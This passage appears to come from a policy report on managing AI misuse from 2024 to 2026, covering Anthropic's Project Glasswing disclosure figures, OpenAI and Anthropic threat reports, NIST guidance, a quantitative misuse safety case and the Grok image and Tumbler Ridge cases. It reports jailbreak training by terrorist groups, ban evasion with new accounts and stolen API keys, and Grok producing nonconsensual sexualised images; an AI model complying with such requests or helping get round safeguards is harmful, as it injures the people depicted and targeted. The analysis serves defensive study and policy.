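The best argument for temporary restrictions is that if governments are slow to prepare, even a few more months before an ability spreads could be valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and they don't object strongly to voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders more time. Toner says that when she questions people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of only a year or two.

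Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that other companies would soon have models as capable. The project was meant to give defenders a head start.

Temporary restrictions can also become permanent, because a government that restricts releases may find reasons to keep doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want supporters of strong intervention to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. Project Glasswing is a chance to check how well defenders use the time gained by delaying a release.

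### How fast defenders fix the flaws that AI finds

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and its other models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which companies and governments use widely. It reports possible flaws to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A public dashboard shows the totals. Soon after the dashboard launched, Coopersmith (2026) copied them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table compares those totals with the ones Anthropic published in November.

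| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650 new ones a month. At their current pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more.

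An outside count found fewer fixes than the 629 shown on Anthropic's dashboard. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. After leaving out duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, a fix rate of about 4%. The ledger and the dashboard carry the same date, and Anthropic's published definitions do not explain the difference. By either count, at least seven in every eight reported flaws were still unpatched.

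Some of the criticism goes too far. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that Anthropic's ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while duplicates rose from two to 1,670. He takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so 15 may be too low for those two months.

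The ledger also leaves out much of the project. It excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). These companies can work much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using another Anthropic tool, mostly on their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defence can therefore be quick when an organisation controls the code and has staff to work on it.

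Volunteer maintainers lack the staff and time. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed longer to design patches, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Checking reports is also slow. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000. It had sent 3,225 of the reports in the November total without an independent check, leaving maintainers to find the false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, looked into 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess.

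Users also take time to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. But according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), attackers start exploiting most of the flaws they use within days of disclosure. The two figures come from different companies' data, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how long users are exposed.

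But defenders can prevent most attacks without fixing every flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, which defenders can try to fix first. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers had just recently gained access to models of similar ability, and the details of most unpatched flaws were still secret.

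AI might eventually speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes a 2026 test in which the password company 1Password asked two leading models to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without also changing how the software behaved. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix. But skilled people still had to check the patches, and a shortage of such people was already slowing repairs. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the leading ones, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still unfixed. More time would have helped, but so would paying more people to check reports and write patches.

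## 2024 to 2026: monitoring and risk management after release

Neither safeguards nor a better-prepared society can stop all misuse, so developers also look for it after they release a model. OpenAI had monitored its customers since GPT-3 but published little about particular cases. In February 2024 it began reporting on groups it had caught misusing its models, and Anthropic followed in March 2025. In the same period, government specialists and researchers worked out how a developer could manage misuse continuously instead of fixing one reported problem after another.

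### From single fixes to a cycle

Anthropic divides this work into six steps on its web page *Threat Intelligence*. Its staff detect suspicious activity, investigate what the user was doing, and try to identify who is behind it. They then ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they learned with governments and other companies.

These investigators follow a person or group across many requests, whereas a patch blocks a particular kind of request. Their work has to continue after a ban because banned users come back. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes the return of an influence operation that probably came from Russia. Its members were using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other models that generate video.

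Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain how Anthropic uses past cases to improve its safeguards. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each user's requests to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors to judge whether an attack is likely to succeed, so the score is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that someone who had built working malware but not yet found a victim would still get attention.

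Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. For example, 69% developed tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A user's technical skill and the number of techniques they asked about predicted risk much less accurately. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and other detection tools to look for behaviour associated with high scores.

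The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of the increase. They also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so these percentages may not hold for all the cyber misuse Anthropic found.

### The operations that developers stopped

By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. Their activities included covert influence operations, scams, hacking, and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations or pressure other countries. OpenAI published further cases throughout 2026.

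Anthropic covers seven kinds of misuse in its September 2026 report: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. It describes nine influence operations, run by governments, state media, private firms and others. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but the report runs only to August 2026, two months after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos.

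OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that offenders typically use AI alongside websites and social media accounts, and may choose different models for different stages of their work. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a Cambodian scam in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some prompts into ChatGPT themselves and also ran an automated chatbot.

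Anthropic describes a French-speaking political hacker who worked alone in spring 2026. The hacker used Claude through stolen API keys and had AI agents check findings from different models. The hacker tracked 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. Banning such a person from one service removes one tool, and someone with a supply of stolen keys may soon regain access.

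OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that offenders were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities. Almost a year later, Anthropic also found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique. But it thought that familiar attacks took much less labour with AI, so that one person could do work that had once needed a team. These findings are compatible, because attackers who can reach more targets are more dangerous even if their techniques stay the same.

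### How two operations came to light

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The first group's users wrote their prompts in Chinese and, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, used VPNs to hide their location. They asked for short comments and images claiming that data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

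The users also asked ChatGPT to edit their own work reports, which described how to create believable accounts and keep Facebook from detecting them. OpenAI then found the text and images on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake. Together, the prompts, work reports and public posts were much stronger evidence than any of them alone. OpenAI judged that the users probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients.

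OpenAI's evidence on the second group was weaker. These users produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. The X accounts that posted them also interacted with accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI had not seen anyone use ChatGPT to write those claims, but it linked the two sets of accounts because they reposted one another and once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. It could not establish exactly who employed the users.

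Neither campaign seems to have reached many real people. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it depends on data centres and the second network attacked it directly. Readers might wrongly conclude that most criticism of data centres comes from China, but the report calls the American debate legitimate and says the first campaign exploited existing public concerns.

Anthropic's investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The project had reported that Wagner created and funded a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, using Claude to write the station's daily output. The user also had Claude draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to the president and to Russia, score staff articles,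 and forge government documents.

Much of this looked like ordinary local journalism. A classifier that checks one request at a time would be unlikely to block a news script, but investigators knew from the tip who was probably behind it. Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection based on the user's behaviour. OpenAI also began an investigation in 2026 after a lead from WhatsApp, and found a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance and gambling scams (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

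### What the companies cannot see

The companies choose which cases to publish, hold most of the evidence and benefit from looking vigilant. They are fairly open about some of the limits. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse", and that it can no longer observe an influence operation once the material leaves Claude. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was "only one part" of the world of AI, and welcomed reports from Google and Anthropic that covered what it could not see.

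These blind spots can hide the most important part of an operation. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that used a front organisation called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put it in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, and it was the first operation at that level that OpenAI had disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, so the ban probably disrupted their reporting more than their propaganda. The reports are also uncertain evidence of what the operation achieved, because the operators had a reason to impress their superior.

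The published figures do not include an estimate of how much misuse the companies missed. Forty networks could be most of those using ChatGPT or a small fraction. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or simply more reporting. The tips from outside suggest that the companies' own monitoring misses some serious operations. Even when monitoring works, someone has to decide what to do with the result, as OpenAI's missed warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed.

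Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said both main factions had set up special AI units, which managed accounts on several platforms and switched to another account when a company blocked one. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they used for weapons and attack planning.

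The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State had offered jailbreak training since 2023 and had trained Boko Haram's commanders. In HSToday's fuller account, former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated visits by foreign trainers between 2023 and 2025, including a session for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Members of the rival faction said they had learned from different jihadist contacts.

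Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the group's methods would work against the latest safeguards. Interviewees may also misremember or exaggerate. Some of what they credit to AI, such as teaching commanders to send fewer fighters after heavy losses, could have come from ordinary experience. But their descriptions of the training and the AI units are good evidence that an organised group can treat refusals and bans as routine obstacles. Developers would miss this ability to work around safeguards if they tested only against people working alone.

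### NIST's guidance on misuse

In January 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a second draft of voluntary guidance for developers of powerful general models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary.
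4. Measure the risk.
5. Reduce it before release.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Publish information about how the organisation manages misuse.

Risk management starts before training, when a developer looks at similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. The developer then describes who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm could follow. It also estimates how likely and how large the added harm would be, compared with what people could already do with other tools.

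Before release, the developer tests the model's abilities and hires a red team, a group of people who try to get past its safeguards. NIST recommends choosing members who have no financial or other stake in a good result. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use, because attackers will keep learning after the tests end. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

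A one-time test measures how well one version of a model withstood one group of testers. Under NIST's approach, the developer keeps revising its estimate of the model's risks after release. It monitors use, asks hosting sites and other distributors to do the same, practises responding to urgent cases, and pays people who report weaknesses. It uses what it learns to help forecast the risks of its next model. For open-weight models, NIST suggests considering a period of closed access before releasing the weights.

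NIST also recommends that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test safeguards in good faith, which would fill a gap that Klyman found in developers' policies. But under the guidance, each organisation decides how much risk is acceptable and which practices suit it, so a developer could follow every step and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

The guidance also seems to have stalled. NIST took comments on the draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the draft's status since that day as "processing consultation".

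### A safety case against misuse

A safety case is an argument that a model's risk stays below a set limit, and it fills one of the gaps in NIST's guidance. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical closed assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. They consider novices acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks.

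The developer first estimates the harm that novices would cause without the assistant, then the harm they would cause with a version that answers everything. Experts judge how many attempts to expect each year, how long people would keep trying, how likely they would be to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. In each case:

Expected harm a year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

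Here *a* is the number of attempts and *D* is the damage from a success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

Next the developer measures how much effort the safeguards add. It gives a red team a list of harmful requests that experts consider typical of a real attempt. Each attacker can try the requests in any order, reword them, search for published jailbreaks or buy jailbreaks on a budget a novice might have. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what an unprotected assistant would give. It then plots a curve for each attacker, relating the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests answered.

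Bans would interrupt this test, so instead of banning attackers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate their effect.

The attackers also need a reason to try hard. Contractors get a bonus for finding weaknesses and own no shares in the developer. People in a public competition earn money only when they obtain an answer. The developer wants the attackers to do at least as well as real novices, so that its estimate of the risk errs on the high side.

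The developer then uses the red team's results to convert the unprotected assistant's risk into the protected one's. Suppose a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day. With an unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the same progress now takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. Writing *u* for the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and *s* for the chance with the safeguards:

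*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, the safeguards do not make success impossible. They make it take longer, and some people give up before they get there.

For example, suppose ten novices attempt an attack each year, and a success would do $10 billion of damage. They lose two days to the safeguards for every day of useful help, so three months with the protected assistant gives them as much help as one month with the unprotected one. All the figures in the table are invented.

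| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.013 | 0.19 | 0.045 |
| Expected damage a year | | $130 million | $1.9 billion | $450 million |

The unprotected assistant adds $1.77 billion a year to the expected damage, and the protected one adds $320 million. If the developer's limit were $500 million, the developer could release only the protected version. But if getting around the safeguards took just one day for each useful day, and the three groups' chances of success were 0.1%, 0.8% and 5%, the protected assistant would add $670 million, which is above the limit. The decision to release can therefore depend on how good the red team is.

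This method counts only the harm that the developer's own assistant adds. If an open-weight model becomes as capable as the assistant, people can do more damage without the assistant, so it adds less harm and looks safer. NIST's guidance has the same feature. Counting only added harm is a reasonable way to judge one company's product, but a developer could meet its limit while the total danger keeps growing.

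### Patching every day and responding within a month

The developer also has to keep the estimate accurate after release, when many more people can look for jailbreaks. In the example, it updates the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours, training them on jailbreaks that its output classifier has caught, people have posted online, or researchers have submitted for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy.

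A novice who finds a universal jailbreak might therefore get only a few useful answers before it stops working. A red-team member could use the same jailbreak to get every answer on the list in one day. To make the test more realistic, the developer updates the safeguards after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Experts in the example judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day.

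Daily patching would be a great improvement on 2023, when popular jailbreaks of GPT-3.5 worked for months. Piet and colleagues got good results by retraining a small detector every week, so daily updates to a classifier look feasible. Retraining the assistant itself every day would be much harder. Updates, however frequent, do not help against a jailbreak the developer does not know about, such as one that trainers pass on in person and whose answers the classifier misses.

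The red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer recalculates the risk as results come in. If it expects the risk to pass the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline with a simulation in which novices start their attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because the novices still needed time to finish their projects. The one-month deadline was arbitrary, and it would be far too long if someone could do serious harm within days.

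Besides the experts' figures, the risk calculation depends on six assumptions:

- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests novices make or their order.
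- Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious figures. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Figures that are too cautious would cause frequent false alarms, which would burden developers for no benefit.

The assumption that attempts are independent is particularly doubtful. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, many attempts become easier at once, and news of it might encourage more people to try. The simulation accounts for attempts becoming easier but not for more people trying. The safety case would not cover Boko Haram as its former members describe it. Its AI units shared methods, had help from abroad and held accounts on several services, so a safeguard that makes lone novices give up might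 only slow them down.

The argument also requires the safeguards to stay in place, so it does not work for open-weight models. It is weak for crimes that need only a few answers, which makes the method much better suited to a long biological weapons project than to a phishing email or a sexualised image.

### Developers' promises and vetted users

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more capable. Laws have since required some of them to publish these frameworks. To limit misuse, the frameworks call for stronger safeguards as models reach higher levels of dangerous ability. In early 2025, as Clymer and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold. Anthropic thought its next model might need a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, and activated them that May.

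A framework of this kind sets out when a developer should add safeguards, while a safety case estimates how much harm would remain once they are in place. Clymer and colleagues therefore begin by turning descriptions such as "high" into a number. Without one, a developer can keep its promise to install strong safeguards and still not know whether they are strong enough. But a number can give a false sense of precision, because experts have to guess at quantities such as how many people will attempt an attack.

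Stronger safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, so developers make exceptions for users they have checked. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block requests for help with activities such as ransomware or mass data theft. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security specialists continue with work that both attackers and defenders do. OpenAI's identity checks for its cybersecurity models serve a similar purpose. NIST also suggests giving only lower-risk users access to the riskiest abilities.

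Vetting keeps some offenders from getting the most dangerous abilities. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because the user cannot easily open another approved account. But an approved user meets fewer refusals, so the red team's measurement of the effort needed to misuse the ordinary version no longer applies. The developer has to rely on the user's honesty and the security of the account.

Criminals are already trying to get past that security. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that stole several developers' API keys from a company in the AI industry, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Other groups have tried to get restricted models through outside testers and programmes for trusted users, so someone the developer never checked may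 end up using an approved account.

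## January to November 2026: the Grok images, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the limits of bans

Monitoring helps only if a company acts well on what it finds. Two cases in early 2026 tested how companies responded to warnings. In the first, users of the chatbot Grok were openly making sexualised images of real people, and its developer had to decide how far to restrict it. In the second, OpenAI had banned a user over signs of possible violence but had not told the police. About eight months after the ban, the user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

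### What people made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to alter photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it usually refused to make nude images but would show people in revealing clothes, so users could get such pictures without a jailbreak.

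Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, the New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

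The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online abuse, made a higher estimate. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly.

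CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may therefore show people who had agreed to them. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported. That sample is small, but even if half the women in the newspaper's 1.8 million images had agreed to them, Grok would have posted 900,000 nonconsensual images in nine days.

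### X's restrictions and what still worked

X first responded by warning users, through its safety account, that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as for other illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then restricted Grok itself in two steps.

| Date in January 2026 | What X did | What people could still do |
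|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | Warned users about illegal content | Make the same images as before |
| 8 January | Limited image-making by Grok's X account to paying users | Pay, or use Grok's own app or website |
| By 15 January | Blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes worldwide, and newly generated images of this kind where they are illegal | Get leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, or sexual images in the app or on the website |

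The restriction to paying users sharply reduced the number of images. After the second step, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This suggests that X had blocked particular kinds of clothing more effectively than it had blocked images that sexualised people without their consent. The 2023 fix to GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness, because it worked best against familiar wording.

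Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new limits. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still made sexualised images, even when the reporters warned it that the subjects did not consent. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. In a second round five days later, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, the fall could easily be due to chance.

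Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, so the technology to refuse them existed. Grok may have complied because xAI invested less in safeguards. According to reports on internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A lawsuit accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, and another complaint alleges that Grok lacked standard safeguards. Vergnolle (2026) mentions both claims in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, but they are allegations, not findings. She believes that Grok's safeguards were missing by choice.

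The restrictions still had a large effect on X. By early February, Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. This is relevant to the argument that fixing one chatbot achieves little because people can use another. Tools for undressing people in photos existed before Grok, but they reached far fewer people. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Many people who would never have looked for such a forum apparently used Grok when they only had to reply to a post. Nobody has measured how many of them moved to Grok's app or to other tools, where they could continue in private.

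### What regulators did about Grok

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, a week after it first contacted X. It wanted to know whether X had done enough to assess and reduce the risk of these images spreading on its network, and to remove them quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. When X announced its new restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

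The investigation soon exposed a gap in the law. On 3 February Ofcom said that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Grok's account on X falls within the Act because people share its images with other users. The Act generally doesn't cover an image that someone makes privately in Grok's app, without a web search, unless the image is pornographic. Even then, the relevant rule requires age checks but does not forbid the image. Ofcom therefore could not investigate xAI for the illegal images that people made with the separate Grok service, although X's restrictions had left the largest opening for making them there.

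Parliament had already made it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, and from 6 February it was also a crime to create or request one. A person who used Grok's app in this way could then be prosecuted, even though Ofcom could not act against the app's owner. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. The ICO is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in enough protection against harmful images.

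The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December.

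Meanwhile, the EU passed a more direct rule that, from 2 December 2026, bans certain AI systems that produce nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban covers systems that companies sell for this purpose and those they put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok, including its app. Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one. The new ban fills a gap, since the Digital Services Act deals with X as a platform, but it will have little effect if cases under it also take a year.

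India, Malaysia and the United States also opened inquiries in January, but Grok kept operating in the US with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). Ofcom was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. It must let X respond to a provisional decision before making a final one, and it warned at the start that such cases usually take months. In September Ofcom also told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. Such measures apply to images from any model, but only after the images have been made.

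### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Anyone on X could see how people were misusing Grok, but the warning signs before the Tumbler Ridge shooting were in private conversations. OpenAI had to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company about them.

On 10 February 2026, according to the police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, after systems that scan for misuse flagged it. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), citing CNN, reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some urged the company to tell the police, but its leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold. OpenAI's chief executive,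 Sam Altman, later apologised for the decision not to tell the police.

OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. The company's vice-president for global policy wrote that in June 2025 it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI described a similar test in a post on its website. It might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*.

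Few people would call an attack eight months away "imminent", so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still decided not to report the account. The rule worked much better for someone who announced an attack for the next day than for someone who seemed dangerous but gave no date.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who came back did not catch her. O'Leary did not give dates for the second account or say what the attacker used it for, so outsiders cannot tell whether it played any part in the shooting.

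A ban without a report also tells users that the company has noticed them, and it stops the company from seeing what they do next unless it recognises them when they return. This matters little for spammers, whom the company mainly wants to be rid of. When a user might kill people, the ban takes away a source of help, but it may also prevent the company from seeing the only warning of an attack.

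### What OpenAI changed

O’Leary made four commitments to Canada. OpenAI would:

- work with the Canadian government and experts to improve its criteria for telling the police about a user;
- set up a direct contact with Canadian police, so that reports reach them quickly;
- direct users in distress to help in their own region, and train its models to calm dangerous conversations;
- get better at detecting banned users who return, and regularly review how sensitive its automated systems are to signs of violence.

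OpenAI had made the most important change several months before the letter, when it loosened its reporting criteria after consulting specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer had to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a report. In June 2025, OpenAI had judged the account by whether it showed credible and imminent *planning*, while the new test was whether there was an imminent and credible *risk*. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account if it discovered it today.

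This statement is difficult to check because OpenAI made it after learning of the shooting, and the public has not seen the conversations. The new criteria would also cover similar accounts, and OpenAI has not published how many there are. Most of their owners will never attack anyone. If OpenAI loosened its criteria several months before late February, it may have done so before the shooting, when it could still have reported the account. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts banned under the old rule.

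By April OpenAI had publicly described the whole process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. If they see signs of serious harm, a more specialised review scores the overall risk against set criteria, with help from mental health experts in difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police only if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, so most bans for violence are known only to the company and the user.

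### Whether companies should report more users to the police

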